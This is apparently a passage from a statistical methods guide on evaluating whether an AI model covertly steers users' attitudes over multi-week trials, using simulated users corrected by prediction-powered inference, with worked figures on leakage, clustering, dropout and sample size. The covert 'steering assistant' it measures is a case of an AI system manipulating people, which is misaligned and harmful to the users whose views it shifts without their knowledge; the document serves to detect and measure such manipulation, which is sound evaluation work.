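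*Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (Van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) could mislead readers on this point. It requires the cohort and the pool to come from the same population, but its outline of a pilot study fills the pool with "synthetic units". Those would meet the requirement only if their characteristics matched the population's. Invented personas are fine for exploration, such as finding steering instructions worth testing on people.

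### Keeping real transcripts out of the simulation

The correction would no longer be valid if the team used the trial's 2,880 real transcripts to calibrate the cohort's counterparts, even though doing so could make them far more realistic. The transcripts show how each person in the cohort responded to the assistant, and the team has no such transcripts for people in the pool.

In the extreme case, counterparts built from the transcripts would reproduce the cohort's outcomes exactly, with averages of 5.0 and 1.0 points, so both rectifiers would be zero. The pool's counterparts would still move 12.0 and 2.2 points. Even after the team had followed 120 people for eight weeks, plain PPI would return the same wrong effect as the simulation alone, 9.8 points, with a margin of about 0.4.

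Less obvious leaks cause the same kind of error on a smaller scale. The team might give each counterpart the topics that the matching participant chose to discuss, or update its profile from a survey in week four. It might also read the cohort's transcripts and rewrite the simulator's prompt to fit them. Topics are the most tempting to leak because simulated users need realistic ones, but the team can take them from the baseline questionnaire or from conversations with people outside the study.

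A simulator that has learned from other people's experiments is less of a problem. PPI requires only that the team didn't train the simulator on the cohort or the pool. Hullman and colleagues note that this is a weaker condition than uncorrected simulation has to meet. A model that has memorised a published persuasion trial has the same advantage in both groups, so the correction still works.

If the team does tune the simulator on cohort data, it must split the data by person, not by session. If it trained on a random 90% of the sessions and tested on the rest, nearly everyone in the test data would also have about 22 sessions in the training data. The simulator could then do well by using patterns specific to those people.

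The simplest safe approach is to set some people aside for tuning, but in a small cohort this leaves few for the correction. If the team used 20 people from each arm for tuning, 40 per arm would remain, and the margin of error would grow from 6.7 to 8.2 points. Tuning would have to raise ρ from 0.35 to about 0.65 just to make up for the loss. Krsteski and colleagues likewise found that, on a fixed budget, most human answers should go to the correction rather than fine-tuning.

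Rotating the groups, much as Cross-PPI does, avoids this loss because every real person still contributes to the correction. The team could divide the cohort into five groups of 24 people, with 12 from each arm. It would tune one version of the simulator on four groups, use it to simulate the fifth, and repeat this until each group had been left out once. Each version would also simulate a fifth of the pool, so that the same simulator produced both sides of each comparison. The team would then average the five resulting estimates.

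### Why not give each person both assistants?

Each real person has an outcome in only one arm, so the team can't check whether the simulator predicts how much *more* a given person would move with the steering assistant than with the unmodified one. Running each simulated counterpart in both arms doesn't help, because the real person has no measured difference to compare with the simulated one. The team can still check how well the simulator predicts who will move within each arm.

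Persuasion often lasts too long for a *crossover design*, in which each person uses both assistants, one after the other, in random order. Comparing people with themselves removes stable differences between them, which could make a small cohort much more informative, but the first assistant's influence has to disappear before the second period. In Velez and colleagues' social-media pilot, 60% of the effect remained after three weeks.

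Suppose the steering assistant moves people 4 points in four weeks, the unmodified assistant has no effect, and 60% of the movement remains at the end of the next four weeks. People who use the unmodified assistant first finish the two periods at 0 and 4 points, which gives the correct difference of 4. People who use the steering assistant first finish at 4 and 2.4 points, a difference of 1.6. The average across both orders is 2.8, or 30% too low. If the team instead measured the change within each period, the steering-first group would change by +4 and then −1.6 points, a difference of 5.6, and the average across both orders would be 4.8, or 20% too high.

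A break between the periods would reduce the error, but it might have to be very long, because Hackenburg and colleagues still detected an effect on attitudes after several months. Analysing only the first period would avoid the error, but the study would then be an ordinary two-arm trial with half the exposure.

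## How should repeated sessions and dropout be handled?

Evaluators should treat the person, not the session, as the unit of analysis. Sessions with the same person resemble one another, so they contain much less information than the same number of sessions with different people. Broska and Howes have extended PPI++ to such data. Dropout is harder to handle because PPI assumes outcomes are missing by chance. If people leave because they dislike being steered, the corrected estimate will be biased.

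### Why 24 sessions are not 24 observations

The worked example so far uses one outcome per person. If the team also asks the attitude question after every session and records the change since baseline, each arm has 60 people × 24 sessions = 1,440 measurements. But someone who has moved 15 points by session 10 will probably be close to that at session 11, so the second answer adds little new information.

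The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variation in session outcomes that lies between people and not within them. With m sessions per person, it determines the *design effect*, the factor by which dependence inflates the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

The second term comes from pairs of sessions. The variance of a sum of 24 independent sessions has 24 terms, one per session. If the sessions are correlated, it also has 24 × 23 covariance terms, each half as large as a variance term when the intraclass correlation is 0.5. The total is then 12.5 times as large as it would be if the sessions were independent, so the 1,440 measurements are equivalent to 1,440/12.5 ≈ 115 independent ones. Adding sessions would hardly help, because even an unlimited number with the same 60 people would be equivalent to only 60/0.5 = 120.

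If session outcomes have a standard deviation of 20 points, treating them as independent would give a margin of error of 1.5 points for the manipulation effect. The correct margin is 5.2 points, and an interval with the 1.5-point margin would contain the true effect only about 42% of the time.

The 5.2 points is still better than the 7.2 points for the final outcome, because averaging removes some of the day-to-day noise. But it applies to the average effect over all 24 sessions. An effect that grew steadily to 4 points by the last session would average only 2.1 points, so the team would be less likely to detect it using the average than using the final outcome.

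A single intraclass correlation is also a simplification. *Generalized Correlation Regression for Disentangling Dependence in Clustered Data* (2025) analyses clinical data in which the correlation between two measurements of the same patient fell as the time between them grew. The formula still works if you use the average correlation over all pairs of sessions, but a one-week pilot would probably overestimate that average for an eight-week study.

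### Adding up each person's sessions

Cluster-Robust PPI++, the method that Broska and Howes developed, uses the same estimate as PPI++ but calculates its variance and tuning weight from totals for each person. In each arm, the team computes two totals per person:

ε = sum of (Y − average Y) over the person's measured sessions

Z = sum of (f − average f) over measured sessions − r × sum of (f − average f) over unmeasured sessions

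A session is measured if it has a real outcome, and r is the ratio of measured to unmeasured sessions. In the worked example, r is 1,440/96,000 = 0.015. People in the cohort have all 24 sessions measured, while people in the baseline pool have none measured, so their ε is zero.

The method accounts for dependence between a person's sessions by adding up their deviations and then squaring the total, instead of squaring each deviation first. Suppose someone is 3 points above average in all 24 sessions. The squared deviations add up to 216, but the squared total is 72² = 5,184. If the same person were 3 points above average in half the sessions and 3 below in the rest, the total would be zero. The totals already reflect the intraclass correlation and any change in it over time, so the method doesn't require an estimate of either.

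With G people, real or simulated, and n measured sessions, the variance of the estimate is:

variance = G × [Var(ε) − 2λ Cov(ε,Z) + λ² Var(Z)] / n²

The best tuning weight follows in the same way as for ordinary PPI++:

λ = Cov(ε,Z) / Var(Z)

The team first computes plain PPI to get a provisional average, uses it to calculate ε, and then estimates λ. With the best weight, the variance is 1 − corr(ε,Z)² times that of the real measurements alone, so the reduction depends on how well the simulation predicts people's totals. A simulator might be good at predicting which of someone's sessions will go badly but poor at predicting who will move overall. Tuning λ on individual sessions would then give the simulator too much weight. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) makes a similar point about paired measurements, where the gain depends on how well predictions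 track differences within a person.

If everyone has the same number of sessions and the team measures real outcomes for either all or none of each person's sessions, the new method gives essentially the same answer as averaging each person's sessions and using ordinary PPI++. It is more useful when people have different numbers of sessions or only some of their sessions have real outcomes.

When people have different numbers of sessions, the team also has to decide whether to average over sessions or over people. Broska and Howes's main formula counts every session equally, so heavy users count more. If one person moved 10 points and had 40 sessions, and another didn't move and had 8, the average over sessions would be 8.3 points and the average over people would be 5. The average over people seems better for a manipulation evaluation, especially because a steering assistant might change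 how often people use it. The more general version of Broska and Howes's formula can estimate the average over people too.

### A test on Japanese television news

Broska and Howes tested the method on 67,062 frames from 2,266 news broadcasts. Human annotators had identified the politicians in every frame, so the researchers knew that the prime minister was on screen 10.9% of the time. A face recognition system supplied the predictions. The intraclass correlation within broadcasts was 0.71 for the prime minister's appearances and 0.50 for the system's errors.

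In each of 2,500 replications, the researchers redrew the broadcasts, revealed some of the human labels and computed a 95% confidence interval. They repeated this with 5% to 95% of frames labelled, either labelling whole broadcasts or drawing frames from all of them. Ordinary PPI++ intervals contained the true value in only 25% to 54% of replications. Cluster-Robust PPI++ intervals contained it in 93% to 95% in every setting except one. The table shows the results with 5% of frames labelled. Typical error is the root mean square error, in percentage points.

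| How the labels were spread | Coverage, ordinary PPI++ | Coverage, cluster-robust | Typical error, labels only | Typical error, cluster-robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole broadcasts | 27% | 88% | 3.18 | 1.36 |
| Frames from all broadcasts | 54% | 95% | 0.88 | 0.73 |

The exception came from labelling whole broadcasts, which left only about 113 broadcasts with any labels. In that case, the 95% intervals contained the true value 88% of the time. Intervals based on the labels alone did little better, at 90%, so most of the problem seems to come from having few labelled clusters rather than from the predictions. The worked example has 120 real people, 60 in each arm, and cohorts of that size may have the same problem.

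The worked example should be easier in some ways because everyone has 24 sessions. Broadcasts contributed between 3 and 438 frames each, so a few long ones could dominate the result. But attitude change in the example could be just as uneven. If most people barely move and a few move 40 points, the estimate and its standard error will both depend heavily on how many of those few are in the cohort.

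Cluster-Robust PPI++ has no small-sample correction yet. For ordinary regression, Broska and Howes point to established corrections and to the wild cluster bootstrap. The corrections typically enlarge the standard errors and replace the normal distribution with a t distribution, which alone would widen the interval by only about 2% with 60 people. The wild cluster bootstrap measures how unusual the real result is by comparing it with results from artificial datasets. It creates each dataset by randomly keeping or flipping the signs of each person's residuals, with the same choice for all of that person's sessions. The team could use these remedies now by replacing PPI++ with the ordinary regression that Arbour and colleagues recommend.

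### More people or more sessions?

When labels were scarce, labelling whole broadcasts nearly doubled the error of Cluster-Robust PPI++ compared with spreading the labels over all broadcasts. When at least half of the frames were labelled, concentrating the labels in whole broadcasts raised the error by at most 7%. The variance formula predicted the error to within 5% in all 209 simulated designs, but it used the true variances and correlations, which a small pilot might estimate badly.

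The design effect shows the same pattern. This is how much 1,440 measurements would be worth with an intraclass correlation of 0.5:

| People | Measurements per person | Equivalent independent measurements |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 24 | 115 |
| 120 | 12 | 222 |
| 240 | 6 | 411 |
| 720 | 2 | 960 |

This is not a reason to replace 60 people followed for eight weeks with 720 people who have two sessions each, because the larger study would estimate only the effect of two sessions. A participant must have 23 sessions before the 24th, whereas an annotator can label the last frame of a broadcast without watching the rest.

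The team could instead ask the same people fewer questions, but that saves less. At the rates Velez and colleagues paid, the seven weekly surveys account for $14 of the $56 a person could earn. Without those surveys, the $6,720 that pays for 120 people would pay for 160, and the margin of error for the final outcome would fall from 7.2 to 6.2 points before any correction. But the team would have no record of how people's views were changing before they dropped out.

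The result applies better to work on transcripts after the trial. Suppose the team can afford human ratings of 288 of the 2,880 real transcripts, such as ratings of how strongly each person pushed back. If the ratings also have an intraclass correlation of 0.5, rating every transcript from 12 people would be worth about 23 independent ratings, while rating two or three from each of the 120 people would be worth about 170. The team should draw the transcripts at random, because the method doesn't allow for choosing them based on the predictions.

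### When people leave

Quitting the assistant is different from quitting the study, because someone who stops using the assistant in week three can still answer the final survey. According to *Pattern-Based Sequential Multiple Imputation for Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2026), trials for chronic conditions now commonly measure patients whether or not they stay on the treatment. Doing the same in a manipulation study would measure the effect of assigning people the steering assistant, whether or not they keep using it. The team should therefore pay participants for the final survey separately from their use of the assistant, as Velez and colleagues did.

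Some people will still not answer. Their outcomes are *missing completely at random* if whether someone answers is unrelated to anything about them, *missing at random* if it depends only on things the team has recorded, and *missing not at random* if it depends on the outcome itself, even among people with identical records. Ordinary PPI needs outcomes to be missing completely at random, as Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*. Drawing the cohort at random satisfies this at the start, but the people who finish may no longer be a random sample.

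Suppose 20 of the 60 people in the steering arm are sceptical of AI. If everyone stayed, the sceptics would move an average of 5 points away from the assistant's side and the other 40 would move an average of 10 points toward it, which gives the 5.0 points in the example. If 12 of the sceptics leave, the remaining 48 people average 7.5 points. Suppose 6 people also leave the unmodified arm for unrelated reasons and its average stays at 1.0. The human estimate of the effect is then 6.5 points instead of 4.0.

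The PPI++ estimate would rise by the same amount, from 3.2 to 5.7 points, if the leavers' simulated counterparts moved as far as everyone else's. If the counterparts instead reflected the difference between leavers and stayers only to the extent that a simulation correlation of 0.35 implies, the correction would remove only about 0.3 of the 2.5 points of bias.

Song and colleagues tested this kind of selection with data on house prices. They made expensive houses 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to have a known price, then estimated how prices related to income and other local characteristics. Every version of PPI they tried gave biased results, as did an analysis of the known prices alone. The bias generally grew as the selection became stronger.

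Dropout has differed between arms in some AI persuasion experiments but not in others. In the UBI trial, the arms lost nearly equal shares of people, and Velez and colleagues found no sign that different kinds of people had left each one. They had planned to reweight the data if either check had failed. These results are only partly reassuring, because their assistant was restrained and they paid people to stay. In one experiment in *Just the Facts* (2026), which studied conversations about conspiracy theories, 5.1% of people in the main treatment dropped out, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Failed connections explained part of this gap. Hackenburg and colleagues found that dropout rates differed between arms in two of their four experiments.

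Those two sets of experiments lasted a single conversation, and longer studies lose more people. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 28 of 183 people dropped out over three weeks, 25 of them before the day-14 survey. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) retained 37% of its participants after about a year.

### Weighting and bounds

The usual remedy is to weight people by the inverse of their estimated probability of staying. In the example, 8 of the 20 sceptics stayed, a probability of 40%, so each of them counts as 2.5 people, while the other 40 people count once each. The weighted average is (20 × −5 + 40 × 10)/60 = 5.0 points, which is what the team would have found if nobody had left. Weighting loses some precision, and the result is about as precise as an unweighted average from 40 people.

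PPI can use the same weights in the rectifier. In Egami and colleagues' formula for the corrected outcome, π becomes the probability of selection multiplied by the probability of staying. Some versions of PPI also model the outcome, and they are consistent if either that model or the model of who stays is correct. *Semiparametric semi-supervised learning for general targets under distribution shift and decaying overlap* (2025) develops such a version for studies in which only a small fraction of people have real outcomes.

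Weighting works here only because the team asked about scepticism at baseline and the 8 sceptics who stayed resemble the 12 who left. If those who left had noticed the steering and reacted worse to it, the weighted estimate would still be too high. *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) cautions that weighting alone doesn't correct for dropout when the treatment causes people to drop out. Weighting also couldn't have represented the sceptics if all 20 had left.

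The team can bound the effect without knowing why people left. Hackenburg and colleagues used Lee bounds, which trim the arm that kept more people until both arms have the same retention rate. In the example, the steering arm kept 80% and the unmodified arm 90%, so the team would drop 6 of the 54 people remaining in the unmodified arm. It would calculate the effect twice, once without the 6 highest outcomes and once without the 6 lowest. If outcomes are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 20 points, trimming moves the arm's average by about 4.3 points in either direction, so the effect lies between 2.2 and 10.8 points, before allowing for sampling error.

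These bounds assume that steering can only make people more likely to leave. They also cover only people who would stay with either assistant, so they exclude anyone the steering drove away. Hackenburg and colleagues' bounds on the AI's advantage over human persuaders stayed above zero, partly because dropout was no more than 5%.

The team can also ask how different the people who dropped out would have to be from those who stayed to change its conclusion. In the example, the effect would disappear only if the 12 people who left the steering arm would have moved an average of 25 points away from the assistant's side had they stayed.

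Another option is to find something that affects whether people answer but not what they would say. *Distribution-free predictive inference with instrumental variables* (2026) gives the example of HIV testing in Zambia, where researchers used the interviewer's identity this way. An evaluator could randomly offer some people a larger bonus for completing the final survey. If the larger bonus brought in more sceptics and lowered the steering arm's average, that would be evidence that the people still missing differ from those who answered.

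As of early December 2026, there seems to be no version of PPI designed for dropout from a study lasting several weeks. Cluster-Robust PPI++ allows some of a person's sessions to be unmeasured, but it assumes that each of that person's sessions is equally likely to be missing. Dropout always removes the last sessions, which are also the ones with the largest effect if the effect builds up over time.

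The closest methods come from research on missing data. *A Unified Framework for Inference with General Missingness Patterns* (2025) includes PPI as a special case and allows different people to be missing different measurements. *Identification and Estimation of Long-Term Treatment Effects with Monotone Missing* (2025) describes a method that fills in each wave of a study from the baseline data and earlier waves. A team could add the simulated outcome as another predictor at each step. Both methods assume that outcomes are missing at random, so they depend on the weekly surveys recording a person's change of mind before they drop out.

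### Simulated users who never quit

In the worked example, every simulated counterpart completes all 24 sessions with both assistants, so the simulation does not show that the steering assistant causes people to drop out.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, using 2,790 conversations with an AI sales agent, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, Chen gave a simulator the real messages so far and asked for the customer's next one. Another model rated the real and simulated messages on a scale from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). For customers who eventually bought, the simulated messages scored 0.09 points higher than the real ones on average. For customers who didn't, the simulated messages scored 0.40 points higher, and 13.5% of them showed resistance, compared with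 25.1% of the real messages.

If counterparts in a manipulation study have the same fault, they will be least accurate for the people who leave, and the team can't measure that error without those people's final outcomes. In the example, the steering arm's rectifier would be −8.0 points if everyone stayed. If the team used only the 48 people who remain, it would be 7.5 − 13.0 = −5.5 points, and the simulator would look more accurate than it is.

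Filling in the missing outcomes with simulated ones would make the estimate worse. If the 12 leavers' simulated counterparts averaged 13.0 points, the steering arm's average would be 8.6 points, which is further from 5.0 than the average without the leavers.

Developers can give simulated users a way to leave. *UserSimCRS v2* (2025), a toolkit for testing recommendation systems, includes a simulator that uses a separate prompt before each message to decide whether to continue the conversation. A similar prompt could be used between sessions to decide whether a simulated user comes back, and the team could compare weekly quitting rates in each arm with the cohort's. But matching the rates wouldn't show that the right simulated users were quitting. When Chen told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient, its overall bias fell by a factor of five, but the gap between buyers and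 non-buyers hardly changed because the simulator now made eventual buyers too reluctant.

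## How many people and how many simulated runs are needed?

Simulated users as good as the best so far reduce the number of real people a multi-week study needs by about 12%. In the worked example, simulating the 4,000 people in the baseline pool adds as much precision as about 8 more real people in each arm, and further simulation would not raise that to 9.

### The ceiling

The variance formula for PPI++ can be rearranged into two parts:

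variance = Var(Y) × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/(n + N)]

The term ρ²/(n + N) covers the differences between people that the simulation predicts, and it shrinks as the team simulates more people. The term (1 − ρ²)/n covers the differences the simulation doesn't predict, and only more real people can shrink it. At ρ = 0.35, the simulation doesn't predict 88% of the variation between people. With 60 real people and a pool of 4,000, more simulation could reduce the sum of the two terms by at most about 0.2%.

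The effective sample size, which Broska and colleagues derived for PPI, is the number of real people who alone would give the same precision. With unlimited simulation it is:

effective sample size = n / (1 − ρ²)

For the worked example, this is 60/0.8775 = 68.4 people per arm. The actual pool of 4,000 gives 68.2, and a pool of 600 would give 67.5. When Chen and colleagues simulated studies with 50 real measurements, the gains also rose quickly at first, then levelled off once there were 10 to 20 predictions for every real measurement.

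A better simulator would help much more than a larger simulated pool. The table shows the effective sample size that 60 people per arm would give with unlimited simulation.

| Simulation correlation (ρ) | Effective people per arm | Margin of error for the manipulation effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 7.2 points |
| 0.20 | 62.5 | 7.0 |
| 0.35 | 68 | 6.7 |
| 0.50 | 80 | 6.2 |
| 0.70 | 118 | 5.1 |
| 0.90 | 316 | 3.1 |

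Precision depends on the square of ρ, so weak correlations improve it very little. Halving the margin of error would take a ρ of 0.87, and a better formula wouldn't change this. Chen and colleagues point out that 1 − ρ² is the theoretical limit for estimating an average from such predictions, at least when the relationship between simulated and real outcomes is linear. If it is curved, fitting the curve could improve precision somewhat more.

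### How many people a trial needs

To plan a trial, the team chooses the smallest effect it wants to detect, Δ, and how often it wants to detect it. The usual choice is 80% of the time, with a test at the 5% level. The standard error then has to be no larger than S = Δ/(1.96 + 0.84). For two arms of equal size and a very large pool, Chen and colleagues give:

people per arm = [Var(Y₁)(1 − ρ₁²) + Var(Y₀)(1 − ρ₀²)] / S²

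Here 1 stands for the steering arm and 0 for the unmodified arm. If the pool is limited, the number needed for a single average is:

n = {Var(Y) − S²N + √[(Var(Y) − S²N)² + 4S²N × Var(Y) × (1 − ρ²)]} / (2S²)

With two similar arms, each can contribute half of the permitted variance, so S²/2 replaces S². The table applies these formulas to three effects. The largest is the overt effect from the eight-week UBI trial, and the smallest is the covert effect from that trial.

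| Effect to detect | People alone, per arm | ρ = 0.35, unlimited pool | ρ = 0.35, pool of 4,000 | ρ at which 60 per arm would be enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 standard deviations (7.2 points) | 122 | 107 | 107 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 standard deviations (4 points) | 393 | 345 | 349 | 0.92 |
| 0.034 standard deviations (0.7 points) | about 13,600 | about 11,900 | about 13,200 | 0.998 |

The worked example is too small to detect any of these effects reliably. It would detect a 4-point effect 19% of the time with people alone and 21% of the time with PPI++. For the smallest effect, a pool of 4,000 hardly helps because the cohort needed is larger than the pool. The sample sizes count only people who answer the final survey. If 19% drop out, as in the UBI trial, the team would have to start with 133 people per arm to finish with 107.

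The formulas are approximations. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, they worked well with normally distributed outcomes and were least accurate with fewer than about 25 real measurements. With very skewed outcomes and small samples, the predicted chance of detecting an effect was off by up to 14 percentage points. A manipulation study could have this problem if most people change very little and a few change a lot.

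Rare outcomes are harder still. One of Chen and colleagues' applications used models to detect melanoma in skin images, 1.8% of which showed it. The best model ranked images fairly well, but it lowered the number of confirmed diagnoses needed only from 1,334 to 1,296, because even a good model flags many more false cases than true ones when true cases are rare. Suppose a simulator correctly identifies 80% of the people who will do something and 80% of those who won't. Then ρ² is 0.36 if half of all people do it, but only 0.04 if 2% do. Simulated users would therefore add little to a study of rare, serious harms, which already needs many people.

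### What studies have gained so far

The formula's gain for the worked example is close to the highest gains achieved by Broska and colleagues (13%) and Krsteski and colleagues (14%). Both of those gains imply a ρ of about 0.35, so the worked example assumes a simulator as good as the best in either study.

Krsteski and colleagues' 14% gain was the largest among 12 combinations of survey question and simulation method, and half of the combinations gained less than 2%. The average tuning weight, λ, was 0.05 for one of their three questions and at most 0.3 for the others, so the simulated answers had little effect on the PPI++ estimates. With λ fixed at 1, all 12 combinations did worse than the human data alone, reducing the effective sample size by 14% to 73%.

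Batistoni and colleagues analysed two vaccination trials and found that simulation improved precision in the Swedish one but not the Ghanaian one. In Ghana, whether people were vaccinated depended largely on their village (the intraclass correlation was 0.65), and the profiles in the prompt didn't show which villages had high uptake.

Better models might not raise these figures much. *Validating language models as study participants* (2025) argues that human behaviour is often too noisy for any model to predict well, which would explain why even huge numbers of simulated answers have increased effective sample sizes by only about 15%. Hullman and colleagues similarly cite studies in which people answered the same question differently on different occasions. If half of the variation in the worked example's outcome were such noise, even a perfect model of each person would reach a ρ of only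 0.71, and the 60 people in each arm could never be worth more than 120. That would be far better than 68, but not enough to replace a cohort several times the size.

### When simulated users make the estimate worse

PPI++ is supposed to keep a bad simulator from distorting the results by giving it a weight near zero. But the team has to estimate that weight from the cohort, and errors in it add noise. The guarantee that PPI++ never does worse than using the human data alone holds only for very large cohorts.

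Mani, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *No Free Lunch*, calculate what happens in small ones. For normally distributed outcomes and a very large pool, the variance compared with that of people alone is:

relative variance = 1 + 1/(n − 1) − ρ² × (n − 2)/(n − 1)

The term 1/(n − 1) is the price of estimating the weight. PPI++ improves on people alone only if the last term is larger, which requires:

ρ > 1/√(n − 2)

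With 60 people in an arm, the threshold is 0.13. It rises to 0.19 with cross-fitting, where each half of the arm supplies the weight for the other half and n/2 replaces n in the formula.

If the simulator were useless, the team would lose the equivalent of only one person per arm by estimating the weight, or two with cross-fitting. But the benefit is also small. At ρ = 0.35, estimating the weight reduces the gain from 8.4 people to about 7, or to between 5 and 6 with cross-fitting. Using the same weight in both arms would roughly halve the loss, because the team could estimate the weight from all 120 people.

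The cohort can't show reliably whether the simulator passes. If the estimated ρ for the 60 people in one arm were 0.35, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.11 to 0.55, which includes values below both thresholds.

Without cross-fitting, the reported interval is too narrow. PPI++ picks the weight that minimizes the estimated variance, but the standard calculation treats that weight as known in advance. Mani and colleagues show that the estimated variance is therefore always lower than that of the human data alone, even when the true variance is higher. On a dataset of protein structures with 20 real measurements and a correlation of 0.81, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

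The error shrinks quickly as the cohort grows. With 60 people and normally distributed outcomes, the standard error would be only about 2% too small. But with 100 people, the same effect would make a useless simulator appear to raise the effective sample size by about 1% on average. The smallest gains that Krsteski and colleagues report are about that size. Van Loon and Kanopka recommend cross-fitting for every estimator with a tuned weight.

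### Baseline answers come first

According to the planning table, detecting the covert effect takes about 13,600 people per arm. Velez and colleagues came close with 2,566 people in total because they had six measurements of each person's attitudes from before the trial. Without adjusting for those measurements, the standard error would have been about 0.04 standard deviations. Judging by their confidence interval, it was about 0.018, so the earlier measurements seem to have removed around 80% of the variance, far more than any simulation of people has.

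The worked example already uses part of this advantage, since its outcome is the change from baseline rather than the final attitude. But the questionnaire also covers people's backgrounds and other opinions, which may help predict whose attitudes will change. Using them requires no extra data collection, because the team already needs them to build the counterparts.

The useful measure of a simulator is therefore its correlation with the part of the outcome that baseline answers don't already predict. Suppose one baseline answer, such as how firmly people hold their view, correlates at −0.30 with real attitude change and −0.50 with simulated change. Adjusting for that answer lowers the simulator's correlation with real change from 0.35 to 0.24. The baseline answer alone gives 60 people as much statistical precision as 66, and adding the simulation raises that only to 70, because the baseline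 answer already supplied half of the simulation's apparent benefit.

Real data can be less favourable. In Arbour and colleagues' green energy experiment, GPT-5.4's predictions added so little to the earlier survey scores that the adjusted correlation was about 0.15. With 60 people per arm, this correlation would narrowly pass Mani and colleagues' threshold without cross-fitting but fail it with cross-fitting.

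However, a language model may predict better than a regression when the cohort is small, because the regression has to estimate from the cohort's data how baseline answers relate to the outcome, while the language model may have already learned this in training. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) measures this advantage as the number of real observations an ordinary prediction algorithm would need to match the language model's accuracy. For respondents to a long-running American household survey, that number was about 20 for predicting hourly wages and about 600 for predicting home ownership. A cohort of 120 would therefore be large enough to train a regression that matches the language model if attitude change is like wages, but too small if it is like home ownership.

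In the Swedish vaccination trial, a regression nearly matched the language models, but it was trained on a pilot of about 1,660 people, far more than a small cohort could provide. The language models needed that pilot too. Without it, the best one reduced the squared error of individual predictions by only 2%, compared with 15–17% after training on it. Batistoni and colleagues note that medical researchers already adjust trial results using a score trained on data from earlier patients, and that regulators accept this. A team with data from a previous persuasion trial could do the same, with or without a language model.

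Each extra variable used for adjustment in the regression uses up some of the information in the data. With 60 people per arm, the team should choose in advance two or three baseline answers to adjust for, instead of including the whole questionnaire.

### Repeated runs of the same counterpart

Simulating the same counterpart twice gives two different outcomes, because a language model picks its words partly at random and the conversations diverge. This run-to-run noise lowers ρ, and averaging several runs removes most of it. If s is the share of the variance in single runs that lies between people, the correlation after averaging k runs is:

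ρ with k runs = ρ with one run / √(s + (1 − s)/k)

A weaker simulator than the one in the worked example might have a ρ of 0.20 for single runs and an s of 0.3. Averaging five runs would raise ρ to 0.30 and averaging ten would raise it to 0.33, but no number of runs would raise it above 0.37. The remaining error comes from what the simulator consistently gets wrong about a person.

Simulating each person several times can therefore be a better use of computing than simulating more people. With this simulator, simulating all 4,000 people in the pool once would add the equivalent of 2.5 people to each arm. Simulating only 400 of them, but running each of them and each cohort member's simulated counterpart ten times, would add the equivalent of about 6.

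The team could do even better by repeating only the runs for the cohort's counterparts. Random noise in those 60 counterparts doesn't average out as it does over the pool's 4,000 people. Ten runs for each counterpart in the cohort and one for each in the pool would be like adding about 7 people per arm, and would take only 540 extra runs per arm. This doesn't bias the estimate, because the average of ten runs has the same expected value as a single run. But the team would have to calculate the variance of the simulated outcomes separately for the cohort and the pool, since PPI++ normally uses a single variance for both.

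The correlation between two runs of the same counterparts is an estimate of s, so the team can find out whether repetition is worthwhile before collecting any human data. If s is 0.9, ten runs would raise ρ only from 0.20 to 0.21. Van Loon and Kanopka also suggest averaging predictions from several language models, which could cancel some of the mistakes that a single model makes every time, but not the mistakes that all the models share.

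### Dividing the budget

At the rates Velez and colleagues paid, adding 8 people to each arm would cost about $900, roughly what the whole simulation is worth to the team in the worked example. UserLM-2.0 costs far less than that, and GPT-5.6-Sol costs far more.

The baseline pool may cost more than the cheap simulation. At $2 per questionnaire, the rate for a weekly survey in the UBI trial, a pool of 4,000 people would cost $8,000, compared with $6,720 for the entire cohort. The team could instead spend that $8,000 on putting another 142 people through the full eight weeks, which would bring each arm to 131 real people and reduce the margin of error from 6.7 points to 4.8.

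A large pool therefore makes sense only if the baseline answers already exist, for instance in a survey panel. Otherwise the team should use the ordinary regression, which needs simulated counterparts only for the people in the cohort. Simulating them with UserLM-2.0 would cost about $6.

When baseline answers are free, the variance formula also gives the best balance between people and simulation. Broska and colleagues introduced this kind of cost calculation for PPI. If every real person also has a simulated counterpart, the best ratio is:

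counterparts per real person = √[ρ²/(1 − ρ²) × cost of a person / cost of a counterpart]

A person costs $56, while a simulated counterpart's 24 sessions in one arm cost about 3 cents with UserLM-2.0. At ρ = 0.35, the best ratio is about 17 counterparts per person, or roughly 1,000 for each arm of 60. With GPT-5.6-Sol, a counterpart costs $49 and the best ratio is 0.4. Since the ratio can't be below one, the team should spend the whole budget on people. Recruiting people and running the study also cost money beyond the payments to participants, so the true balance favours simulation somewhat more.

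Van Loon and Kanopka's software finds the best way to split a budget between people and simulated participants. In their example, a person costs $5, a prediction costs one cent and the budget is $5,000. The software recommends 970 people and 7,500 simulated participants, which gives the precision of about 1,900 people. This gain in precision is much larger than any in the published studies because the example's predictions are artificial. They were made by adding random noise to the real outcomes, and their correlations with those outcomes are about 0.64 and 0.77.

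All of these calculations require a value for ρ, which the team doesn't know before the trial. Van Loon and Kanopka advise running a pilot, and their illustration uses 100 people. This is hardly practical for an eight-week study, since the pilot would be almost as large as the cohort and take just as long. It would also give an imprecise estimate of ρ. An estimate of 0.35 from 100 people has a confidence interval from about 0.17 to 0.51, and across that interval the number of people needed to detect a 4-point effect ranges from 382 to 290 per arm.

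A pilot is even less useful for estimating the effect's size. In Batistoni and colleagues' Swedish trial, a payment raised vaccination by 1.6 percentage points in the pilot and by 4.7 points among the participants held back for testing. Planning from the pilot's figure would have called for nearly nine times as many people as planning from the second figure. In Ghana, the pilot estimate of one effect had the wrong sign. The team should plan for the smallest effect that would matter and recruit as if ρ were zero. If the simulation helps, the interval will be narrower than planned.

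### Would the cohort be enough on its own?

Hullman and colleagues object that a cohort large enough to correct the simulation may be large enough to make the simulation unnecessary. This objection largely holds in the worked example. The simulation reduces the margin of error by only half a point, and the baseline answers would have provided some of that reduction without it.

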